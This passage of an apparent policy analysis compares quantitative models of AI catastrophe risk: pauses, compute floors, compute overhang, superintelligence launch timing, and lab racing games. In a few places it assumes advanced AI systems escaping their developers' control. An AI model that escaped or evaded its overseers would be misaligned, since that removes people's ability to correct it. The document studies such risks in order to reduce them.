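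Gan tests a version of this argument with a 12-month pause that moves research computing power into safety, after which the company repeats its original path. With the constant learning rate, the best time for the pause is the start, where it lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. The start is still best if learning instead becomes three times as productive over the period. If half of what researchers learn about early systems stops being useful for the final ones, the best date is month 2.1, with a negligible gain over the start. A long wait is best only with both changes. The best date is then month 9.2, when the pause lowers the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 at the start.

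The AI Futures Project may be right that it is better to pause later, but only up to the middle of the period. In the last weeks, the danger of pausing outweighs the benefit.

That danger depends on Gan's assumption that a pause stops new development but leaves the most capable existing system in operation. A government could also order the company to withdraw that system and go back to an older one, as the AI Futures Project suggests for a system caught misbehaving. At month 17, the hazard of standing still would have to fall from 0.183 to below 0.057 for the pause to be worthwhile. Withdrawing the newest system might well achieve that, unless the danger is that it has already escaped its developers' control.

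### If safety research achieves nothing

The harshest test of a slowdown is to set the learning rate to zero. Gan does this for several rules, keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent. Each rule that slows development uses up about the year that a rival would need to catch up. (The rival's own reaction isn't in the model.)

| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Compute floors: minimum shares for customers and safety research | +5.4 points |
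| Lag: capability research may use only older AI systems | +16.8 points |
| Safety floor: more safety research, paid for out of customers' share | 0 |
| 12-month pause at the start | −4.7 points |
| 12-month pause from month 15 | +7.7 points |

Compute floors raise the risk by slowing development. They cut capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of computing power, which divides its speed by √(50/7.7), or about 2.5, for any given system and date. The company reaches the end at month 30 instead of month 18 and spends longer at every level, so state hazard rises while step hazard stays the same.

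Under a lag, research must rely on AI systems from 21 months earlier (the AI Futures Project's own example is nine months). Early on this makes little difference, because old and new systems are about equally good at research. Towards the end, the newest systems are so much better that relying on older ones seriously hampers research, so the company slows down most when each month is most dangerous. The AI Futures Project likes the lag partly because it has larger effects when takeoff is fast and therefore riskier. If safety research is useless, the extra time at the end raises the risk.

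An early pause still lowers the risk when nobody learns anything from it, because computing power keeps growing. It quadruples during the year of waiting, so the company resumes at twice its original research speed and reaches the end only 5.2 months late. Waiting adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, a small amount because the first system is not very dangerous. Passing through the later levels faster subtracts 0.201. The net change of −0.173 lowers the risk from 75 to about 70 percent.

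This pause lowers the risk by speeding up the dangerous period. A stricter version that also froze the company's computing power for the year would remove that benefit and leave only the 0.028 added by waiting, which raises the risk by 0.7 points. The benefit barely changes with the starting date, while the harm from waiting grows. The two are equal for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and later pauses raise the risk. If the period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, that threshold moves to month 30.

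Zero is an extreme value, and Gan doesn't present it as plausible. Compute floors raise the risk by 4.6 points at a hundredth of the fitted learning rate and lower it by 15.3 points at a quarter of that rate. Interpolating between those results puts the reversal at only about 7 percent of the fitted rate. Going by this model alone, a government confident that safety research achieves at least a tenth of what Gan assumes could therefore adopt the floors without worrying that they would raise the risk.

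The safety floor doesn't slow capability research, so if the safety research proves useless, customers lose some service but the danger doesn't increase. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that, at the fitted learning rate, a regulator can lower the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability by moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period. For the same loss of services, the best rule in the comparison that could also slow capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. This is a strong case for moving customers' computing power to safety research before arguing about delay, although the advantage shrinks if the regulator can accept a larger loss of services. The AI Futures Project also points out that much safety research improves capabilities too, and that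 regulators will find it hard to tell the two apart.

### What else changes if research is weak?

The sign can also depend on what the analyst holds constant. Suppose safety research is half as productive as Gan's fit implies, and the government has capped the monthly hazard at a level that would have required a year's delay at the fitted rate. The company then has to slow down far more to stay under the cap.

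Gan works this out in two ways, using the same rule and the same research productivity in both. If the risk at full speed is held at 75 percent, the cap raises the risk to 81.6 percent. If the functions h and k are held fixed instead, weaker research also leaves the company less protected at full speed, so the risk there is 93.5 percent and the cap lowers it to 88.1 percent.

This is the problem of correlated inputs again. An analyst who based the 75 percent on a guess about how well safety research would go should raise it after learning that the research is weak, and would then keep the cap. But if the 75 percent came from a source that had already allowed for weak research, the analyst has no reason to raise it and would drop the cap. Either way, the delay is more than two years, so a regulator who cares about the rival would probably have to relax the cap.

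At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the disagreement disappears and the cap raises the risk under both conventions, by 20 points under one and 0.7 points under the other.

### Compute overhang

Many people who worry about pauses fear the same catch-up that makes Gan's early pause look good. A compute overhang is unused computing power that builds up during a pause and allows faster progress afterwards. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a large overhang, leading to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves. Its plan for such an agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction" for this reason, though it considers the problem less important for a shorter, domestic slowdown.

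Whether the catch-up is dangerous depends on how step hazard responds to speed. Gan makes it proportional to speed, so doubling the speed doubles the hazard per month but halves the number of months the company needs, leaving the total unchanged. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of technological progress and catastrophe, more generally makes the hazard proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total hazard over a given range of technology by 2^(ζ−1). The total falls by 29 percent if ζ = 0.5, stays the same if ζ = 1, and doubles if ζ = 2.

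The exponent could plausibly be above 1. A company that trains new systems twice as fast, with the same number of people checking them, may start training the next system before anyone notices what is wrong with the last. The exponent could also be below 1 if one set of precautions protects many experiments at once.

Gan says that the early-pause result would be in doubt if the hazard rose more than proportionally, but doesn't calculate how much more. We can calculate this from the published formulas if we measure speed relative to full speed at the same level of capability and keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent. If safety research achieves nothing, the 12-month pause at the start stops helping at a ζ of about 1.6 and raises the risk by nearly 3 percentage points at ζ = 2. At the fitted learning rate, however, the pause would do harm only if ζ exceeded about 3.7.

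Compute overhang is therefore a serious objection to an early pause mainly for people who also expect little from safety research. An exponent of 1.6 is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured the exponent. An exponent of 3.7 would mean that doubling the speed makes the same progress more than six times as dangerous.

A regulator could also prevent the catch-up by limiting the company's computing power. After a year's pause, the company needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to repeat its original path at the original speed. A limit of an eighth would make ζ irrelevant, but it would also remove the benefit of passing quickly through the dangerous levels. The pause would then again help only if researchers learned from it at a fiftieth of the fitted rate or more.

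### Does safety come with time or with technology?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the current level of technology, so faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, including the dangerous ones. Compute floors have the opposite effect in the version of Gan's model where safety research is useless. If technology eventually becomes safe, getting there sooner lowers the total risk, but if it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. The gain from faster progress can be small. In their numerical example, skipping ten years of danger raises the probability of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

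That argument assumes that safety measures speed up along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample in which the danger grows with technology but safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, in proportion to (1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time and humanity has a 14 percent chance of survival. If it grows instead as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard adds up without limit and the chance of survival is zero.

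Gan's model is much closer to this counterexample. In it, safety knowledge grows each month at a rate that depends on safety research's share of computing power, not on how advanced the AI is, so safety can catch up during a pause. If safety researchers could learn little until they had stronger systems to study, a pause would slow both safety and capability, and the argument for speed would regain much of its force. People who disagree about pauses could usefully examine how much safety research has achieved while the systems under study hardly changed.

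Wealth is another part of the case for speed. A richer society gives up less by spending more on safety, and it has more to lose. Under the best possible policy, with precautions already under way, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration lowers the risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

Here β measures how strongly the hazard falls when society gives up consumption, and γ (above 1) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. They assume β is above 1 and note that standard estimates of γ are 2 or less, so the switching value of ζ is above 2, compared with 1 when there is no policy. They warn that this form of the model probably understates how much consumption society must give up to protect against several risks at once, and that bad enough policy can overturn the result.

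Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results also concern technology as a whole, whereas a pause in AI alone would let vaccine research and the detection of new diseases continue. They accept that holding back particular dangerous technologies may work better than changing the speed of everything, and say they aren't arguing against regulating risky technologies. In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. This is a better argument against stopping technological progress permanently than against pausing one field for a year, because a world that stops permanently while some hazard remains will keep facing that hazard.

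### When to launch a superintelligence

Other models leave out the gradual growth in AI capability and address when to launch a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, given that each month of delay has a downside. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, posted by Damon Binder in 2021, is a very small one. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises it as a model in which a background risk builds up while the world waits, and the launch carries a one-off risk that safety work reduces. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

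Binder's condition is Gan's condition in another form. Write the probability of a successful launch as e^(−A). If research reduces A by a fraction m each month, the probability of success grows at a rate of mA a month. Waiting is worthwhile as long as mA is greater than the background hazard, which corresponds to w in Gan's model. But Gan's w is the danger from AI systems already in use, so it grows as they improve. A planner who used Binder's condition with a constant background hazard would miss why late pauses backfire.

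Bostrom instead judges outcomes by what would be best for people alive now, who will die of other causes if they wait too long for superintelligence. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. If the only choice is between launching at once and never launching, launching at once gives a longer expected life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97 percent.

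If waiting makes the launch safer, the case for waiting depends on how fast safety improves. Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. A rough calculation with the same life expectancies shows why. It assumes that a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and that about 2.5 percent of people die during each year of delay.

- If safety work cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, the chance of success grows by only about 1 percent a year, less than the 2.5 percent lost to other deaths, so it's best to launch now.
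- At 10 percent a year, it's best to wait about nine years.
- At 90 percent a year, the risk falls so quickly that 20 months are enough.

Learning that safety research is less productive than expected can be a reason either to wait longer or not to wait at all.

Discounting future years can also lengthen or shorten the best delay. Someone who cares less about later years gives less weight to the centuries of life that a successful launch would add, and more to the risk of dying soon, so a discount rate of 3 percent a year lengthens the best delay. But if the launch would also improve the quality of life by a large enough amount, a higher discount rate favors launching earlier, because waiting postpones that improvement.

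In Bostrom's timing model, waiting only makes the launch safer, so none of these reversals means that waiting makes an AI catastrophe more likely. The advice changes because Bostrom also counts deaths from illness and old age, which an official concerned only with the probability of catastrophe would leave out.

Bostrom wrote the paper partly in answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a global ban on advanced AI. Others have compared building it to Russian roulette and called even a 1-in-10 risk of extinction irresponsible. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it, and that a better comparison is risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The two sides may be closer in theory than they sound, since in Bostrom's model it is also best never to launch if the initial risk is extremely high and safety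 work achieves almost nothing, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe roughly that.

A stronger objection is that the surgery comparison leaves out future generations. A patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent all future people from existing, as human extinction would. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction and leaves the wider question for later work, but notes that an earlier paper, from 2003, reached a very different conclusion. If all future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. A government that gives future people substantial weight can't choose a launch date using calculations that leave them out.

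Bostrom's advice also seems to conflict with Gan's. For many settings, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), whereas Gan's model favours pausing at the start. In terms of v = mA − w, a late pause is worthwhile if researchers learn much faster once they have the finished system to study, which raises m, and if developers can keep that system contained during the pause, which lowers w. Gan's standard scenario has neither feature. If developers can't contain the finished system, a late pause comes at the most dangerous time.

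## When would a safety measure make a race more dangerous?

Gan's calculations about pauses and compute floors cover one company and leave out its competitors. But when a company slows down, takes more precautions or warns the public about a danger, it changes its rivals' incentives. Their response can cancel part of the benefit or outweigh it.

In the licensing example, the rule directly lowers the risk by 2 points, and at q = 0.1 the developers' response raises it by 0.7 points. This offset is only partial, so the rule is still worth having. Above q = 2/7, the response outweighs the direct effect and the rule raises the risk overall. Competitors' responses are therefore a reason to reject a safety measure only if they would offset all of its safety gain.

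### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model that many later ones build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The smaller µ is, the more the outcome of the race depends on how much safety each team gives up rather than on its capability.

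A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, at an expected cost of ε/n. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its safety alone, the two are equal, which gives

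s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula exceeds 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, for a risk of 80 percent. If the two teams were half as hostile, they would take full precautions and the risk would disappear.

### Should rivals know how far ahead they are?

The risk changes once teams learn about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes few precautions if it is weak, since it needs the extra speed. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins but takes only as much care as its lead allows. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks for two teams:

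| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In both rows, risk is lowest when companies don't know how capable the systems are, but a regulator can't realistically take that knowledge away. It could more plausibly require companies to tell one another how capable their systems are, which moves them from the third column to the fourth. That lowers the risk by 14 points in the first row and raises it by 8 in the second. Whether disclosure raises or lowers risk therefore depends on how hostile the companies are and how much cutting corners helps them.

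Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more favourable to transparency. They model two firms that choose how fast to advance over time, and find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until deployment. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so information only shows them how much risk they need to take. In a continuing race, a firm can respond when it sees a rival speed up, and the rival knows this. Disclosure is more useful when companies are already holding back and want to check that others are too.

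A lab that warns of a hazard in its most advanced system also reveals that it has built such a system, and rivals may speed up in response. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) finds that this only partly offsets the benefit of voluntary warnings, which still lower the expected risk of accidents. Outside rewards for reporting improve safety less reliably, because they prompt more warnings but also make rivals speed up more after each one. Safety is greatest when these rewards are limited, and offering the same reward for confidential reports reduces the rivals' response.

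### How the length of a race changes the advice

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies that have earned others the most. Pairs of developers race through W rounds of work towards a large prize B. In each round they also share a smaller income b from the products they have so far. A careful developer pays a cost c per round. A reckless one avoids this cost and works s times as fast (s now stands for speed), but has an accident with probability p and loses everything. Inspectors may also catch it in any round, and it then earns nothing from that round's products. Some developers always take care, some never do, and some start carefully and then copy their opponent's last move.

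In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. If everyone is reckless, they finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so they are better off being careful if

p > 1 − 1/s.

They won't necessarily choose to be. Against an opponent equally likely to be careful or reckless, a careful developer wins half the prize in one case and nothing in the other. A reckless one wins the whole prize in the first case and half in the second, which is three times as much, and wins it s times as fast. So care spreads through the population only if

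p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If recklessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers take care without regulation. Between the thresholds, they race recklessly even though they would all gain from a rule against it. Below 33 percent, they are also reckless, but they benefit from it, so a rule that slows them lowers their average earnings.

A long race can reverse the advice. The table uses Han and colleagues' payoffs with an accident risk of 40 percent and a 30 percent chance per round of catching a reckless developer. The prize is 10,000, the income per round is 4 and the cost of care is 1.

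| | 100 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round if all are careful | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| Average earnings per round if all are reckless | 46.1 | 1.1 |
| Behaviour that tends to spread | Recklessness | Care |
| Regulation that raises earnings | Require more care | Inspect less |

Spread over a million rounds, the prize is worth only a hundredth of a unit per round, so developers care mainly about income from their current products. A reckless developer risks losing that income to its rival whenever inspectors catch it, and that risk is enough to make being careful the more successful strategy. But developers would all earn slightly more if none of them paid for safety and they accepted the accidents.

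Only the effect on developers' earnings reverses between short and long races. Requiring care makes accidents less likely in both, so someone who wants only to prevent a disaster has no reason to inspect less. The 33 percent threshold also depends on outsiders' losses. If the rest of the world's losses from an accident in a short race were nine times the reckless developer's, the threshold would fall to about 3 percent. Han and colleagues' case against regulation is good for product failures that mostly hurt the company responsible, but poor for catastrophes.

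Two follow-ups qualify these results. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) adds punishment that slows unsafe developers. The punishment generally reduces unsafe behaviour, but if the risk is low, very efficient punishment suppresses useful innovation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on a network where a few have many connections, instead of having everyone compete with everyone. Recklessness becomes rarer in almost every region, and there is less need for regulation. Regular grids, where all developers have the same number of neighbours, make little difference.

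### Spending safety on performance

Better safety research can have these problems too, because a company can use it to build a more powerful system at the same risk instead of the same system at less risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model of this choice, the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three colleagues developed.

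Each level of safety limits the performance a company can reach, and a safety discovery raises that limit. People often take more risks when an activity becomes safer, as some cyclists may with helmets, but this usually cancels only part of the safety gain. Competition strengthens this tendency to take more risks because extra performance also takes business from rivals.

How much of a safety gain companies trade for better performance depends on how far they already push performance. If pushing further would be prohibitively expensive, they keep the gain and the risk falls. Safety research therefore reduces risk most reliably when companies care little about safety, because they have already pushed performance that far. Companies that had been holding back for safety's sake can still push further, so small discoveries may not reduce risk at all. Only a discovery large enough to bring these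 companies to the limits of performance is sure to help.

We can reproduce this pattern by adding safety research to Armstrong and colleagues' race between two hostile teams that know nobody's capability (µ = 1, e = 1). If the research removes the same fraction of the danger at every level of precaution, the winner causes a disaster with probability k(1 − s) instead of 1 − s. By the same reasoning as before, the teams give up precautions until the chance of success is k/2 or they have no precautions left.

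| Danger removed by research | Safety level the teams choose | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 33% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 75% | 0 | 25% |

When research reduces the danger, giving up a precaution adds less risk but gains a team just as much ground in the race, so teams give up more precautions. Research that removes less than half of the danger therefore makes a disaster more likely. Once the teams have dropped all their precautions, further research can only make a disaster less likely.

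Modeling Cooperation thinks such a reversal is possible but highly unlikely in practice. It requires a safety discovery that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. The example above assumes such a discovery and uses a very simple rule. Real safety techniques often work on today's systems and fail on stronger ones, which discourages companies from relying on them to push performance much further. It seems better to assume by default that the companies' response offsets only part of the safety gain.

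### How much do racing labs give back?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the offset by placing three competing labs in the takeoff model. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for commercial leadership, which Gan assumes is worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

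A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by enough to make up for what the lab loses. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For an industry under a common rule it is r, the monthly discount rate, or 0.25 percent. For each of N racing labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of industry value and κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds. The discount rate is multiplied by N because a lab counts only its own share of the hazard its speed adds. The second term is the value of the odds it takes from rivals. With three labs the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

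Gan sets κ so that racing labs devote half of their computing power to capability research, which reproduces the familiar 18-month period and 75 percent risk. The common rule that best serves the labs' joint interests would cut that share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent.

Gan then raises every lab's safety share. The second column below, calculated from Gan's equations, shows what would happen if the labs didn't respond.

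| Safety share | Risk if research stays at 50% | Research share the labs choose | Risk after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 65% | 59% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 46% | 75% | 53.6% |

Faster racing cancels about a quarter of the gain. Most of the danger that remains at a 25 percent safety share exists because five times as much computing power makes safety research only 1.6 times as fast. The labs have also reached a limit like the one in the safety-performance tradeoff model, because they have already moved all the computing power that served customers into research. When Gan makes safety research more productive instead, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. The safety measure does not come close to making the race more dangerous in any of these cases.

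Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and leaves each company free to choose its speed. Gan estimates that it won't slow the race, because a lab still gains as much from speeding up as before. It can lower the risk if the audits lead to more or better safety work, but even a fivefold increase in safety research would leave the risk above 50 percent.

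A common rule on speed looks far better than the accord if it can last 69 months, but few governments would accept that with a foreign rival close behind. If the rule can delay the labs by at most 12 months, the risk is 47 percent, only about 7 points lower than when labs race with a 25 percent safety share. The advantage of limiting speed therefore depends heavily on how long the limit can last.

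### If one company slows down

If one of the three labs alone adopts the common rule's very slow pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have fallen only to about 61 percent. Their response therefore adds to the benefit, although the lab still achieves only 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

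For small acts of restraint, Gan shows that the response can go either way. When one lab slows down, each rival becomes likelier to win the prize. It then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a rival with a one-in-three chance also moves closer to an even contest, where each month of speed gains more ground, and that is a reason to speed up. Rivals slow down if the ratio of the prize to the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins is greater than

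N(N − 2),

and speed up if it is smaller. In terms of the prize's share of industry value, the switching value is (N − 2)/(N − 1), which is zero for two labs, a half for three and two thirds for four.

Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize share of exactly a half, so it lies on the boundary and rivals don't respond to a small change. A slightly smaller prize would make them speed up. An observer couldn't tell from the labs' speed which side of the boundary they are on, because their speed depends only on the product of κ and π. A large prize that a head start does little to secure can produce the same speed as a small prize that a head start nearly guarantees.

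A lab that slows down lowers the total risk unless its rivals speed up enough to add more hazard than it removes. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If one of Gan's three labs stopped all capability research for six weeks at the start of the takeoff period, then followed its original path six weeks late while its rivals carried on as before, Gan's formulas imply that the risk would fall from 75 to about 73.7 percent. If all three labs stopped, it would fall to about 71 percent. Anthropic's delay would probably achieve less, because delaying one training run is a much smaller step than stopping all research.

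Both rivals would have to raise their research share from 50 to about 59 percent for the whole period to cancel the benefit of one lab's six-week stop. The stop would lower that lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33 to 31 percent, which gives its rivals little reason to respond that strongly. A short delay by one company is therefore unlikely to backfire in this model, but it also does little good unless others join in.

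Others expect restraint to spread. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, explains that competitors should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to more caution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly argue that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

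There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This reciprocity would help restraint spread, but a company that slows down alone and falls behind would face growing pressure to abandon its own precautions. Players in a laboratory game risk much less than AI companies do, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of these responses than of their strength.

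### Fewer labs, less computing power or open research

If each racing lab makes the others go faster, a government might want fewer of them. In Gan's main version, the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, and each contributes an equal share. An extra lab then raises the hurdle partly because everyone is responsible for a smaller share of the danger. Alternatively, each lab could bring its own fixed hazard, as seems natural if every lab has a separate system that might escape control. The hurdles, calculated from Gan's formulas, are quite different (a higher hurdle means faster racing):

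| Number of labs | Hurdle if the total hazard is fixed | Hurdle if each lab's hazard is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

In the last column, a fourth lab slows each of the others slightly, because the prize is now a smaller part of what the industry stands to lose. But it also adds a source of danger, and Gan finds that in this case the total risk rises with each added lab, up to five. The effect of an added lab on speed changes sign, but its effect on risk doesn't. If the total hazard is fixed instead, the risk rises from 53 percent with two labs to 81 percent with four, and a fifth lab adds no risk because four already race as fast as they can.

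In Armstrong and colleagues' model, merging teams can make a race more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability and e = 0.5, merging five teams into two lowers the risk from 72 to 56 percent if µ = 1, but raises it from 1.3 to 3 percent if µ = 5. The effect changes sign at µ ≈ 3.8. Mergers can raise the risk because only weak teams cut corners in this version, and with fewer teams it is more likely that all of them are weak. Mergers raise the risk only where skill matters so much more than corner-cutting that the risk is already small, so the result is a weak objection to mergers in a dangerous race.

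In an industry with few firms, a government that restricts computing power may delay artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks) but make it more dangerous when it arrives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom once it arrives changes sign at a critical number of firms. With many firms, extra resources raise the risk, because firms race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, knowing that a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway. With few firms, extra resources can go partly into safety and lower the risk. UChicago Harris suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each, or adding a cautious public project that encourages private firms to slow down.

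Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab had to publish its capability discoveries immediately, the labs would choose the same slow pace as under the best common rule. Both reasons for racing would disappear, because all labs would advance together, with none able to gain a head start, and each lab's research would add to the danger of every system, including its own.

Real open-source releases are unlikely to have this effect. They usually come after a delay, which gives the publishing lab a head start. Labs also keep some research private and can race with that. Gan's racing model leaves out foreign rivals, who can read whatever the labs publish. It also treats catastrophe as a failure to control AI, so it omits the danger of criminals or terrorists using published systems. Gan's argument is a good reason to expect complete and simultaneous publication to reduce racing, but a government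 can't infer from it that partial publication helps even slightly.

### If fear of disaster holds rivals back

Making a race safer can also make it more attractive. In the two-state model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, pausing is safe and racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. The cost of a catastrophe, C, is measured in multiples of the value of winning safely. Suppose that the states are equally capable, that losing is worth nothing and that the more capable state is very likely to win (σ = 0.1 in the model). They then agree on a standard that makes racing slower and cuts its risk to 5 percent. The model's formulas give these stable outcomes:

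| Cost of catastrophe, C | Racing carries a 15% risk | Racing carries a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.6 to 2.9 | Both race or both pause | Both race |
| 2.9 to 5.2 | Both race or both pause | Both race or both pause |
| 5.2 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

If C is 2 and the states were pausing, the standard gives them a reason to race again, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 5 percent. If they were already racing, the chance falls from 15 to 5 percent. If C is 7, the standard reduces the risk by more than its direct effect, because a careful racer gains so little speed that each state would rather pause whatever the other does. A race that might have continued then ends. No mutual pause exists today, so the standard could undermine one only in the future, and it would be worth adopting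 now.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern with two firms. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, restraint is the only equilibrium when it is high, and either can occur in between. Faster progress on safety favours restraint. A measure that makes accidents less likely at a given level of capability could therefore encourage a race, while one that speeds up safety research could discourage it.

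*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which fear does not restrain competitors at all. Every player bears the loss from a catastrophe, so the loss drops out of the comparison that decides when to deploy, and a worse catastrophe does not slow the race. This removes one objection to safety measures, because players whom danger doesn't deter won't race harder when the danger falls. Whether fear restrains a state depends on whether it thinks its own restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. A state that expects its rival to cause the same disaster slightly later has no reason to hold back.

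*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if two rival countries are only moderately hostile, or the country behind is not very capable, the country behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A safety measure that slows the leader could therefore let the other country catch up and use the technology.

*Agreements Have a Clock* describes a case in which safety measures do make a race more dangerous. The follower starts six months behind and keeps racing, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries. If the leader caps its monthly hazard, or lets its researchers use only older AI systems, its own probability of catastrophe falls but the world's rises. Both rules slow the leader most at the end of the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Compute floors spread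 the delay more evenly. Restricting the follower's access to discoveries would also give the leader more time, while open research would give it less.

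## What happens when a model leaves out a way to do harm?

An analyst can model a rival's reaction only after somebody has thought of it. Suppose again that q, the probability that the licensing rule moves development to a less careful actor, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The rule then lowers the risk by 0.25 points on average. If the rule also does harm in a way that the influence diagram omits, and this harm adds 0.3 points, the rule actually raises the risk by 0.05 points on average and the government should reject it.

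Each Monte Carlo run draws a new q, but the omitted harm is zero in every run, so more runs only make the wrong average more precise. An analyst who had overlooked relocation would be even more misled, because if the rule multiplies the risk by a factor between 0.6 and 1, it does no harm in any run, and the analyst might report near certainty that it helps.

A partial exception is an omitted harm that arises only when development moves. If it adds one percentage point of risk, the effect is the same as raising r, the risk under the displaced actor, from 15 to 16 percent, so a generous range for r would cover it. A harm that arises when developers stay needs its own arrow in the model.

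### How large would the omitted harm have to be?

An analyst can calculate how much total harm the omitted pathways would have to cause to reverse the advice, even though nobody can list them all. If the modelled net effect is N and the omitted pathways add M, the true net effect is N + M, so the switching value of M is −N. For the licensing rule, the switching value is 0.25 points.

A single pathway adds the probability that it operates multiplied by the increase in risk if it does. A 25 percent chance of one extra point would cancel the rule's benefit, as would a 5 percent chance of five extra points. The analyst then checks whether any evidence rules out an effect of that size. Epidemiologists similarly calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain away a link between a habit and a disease.

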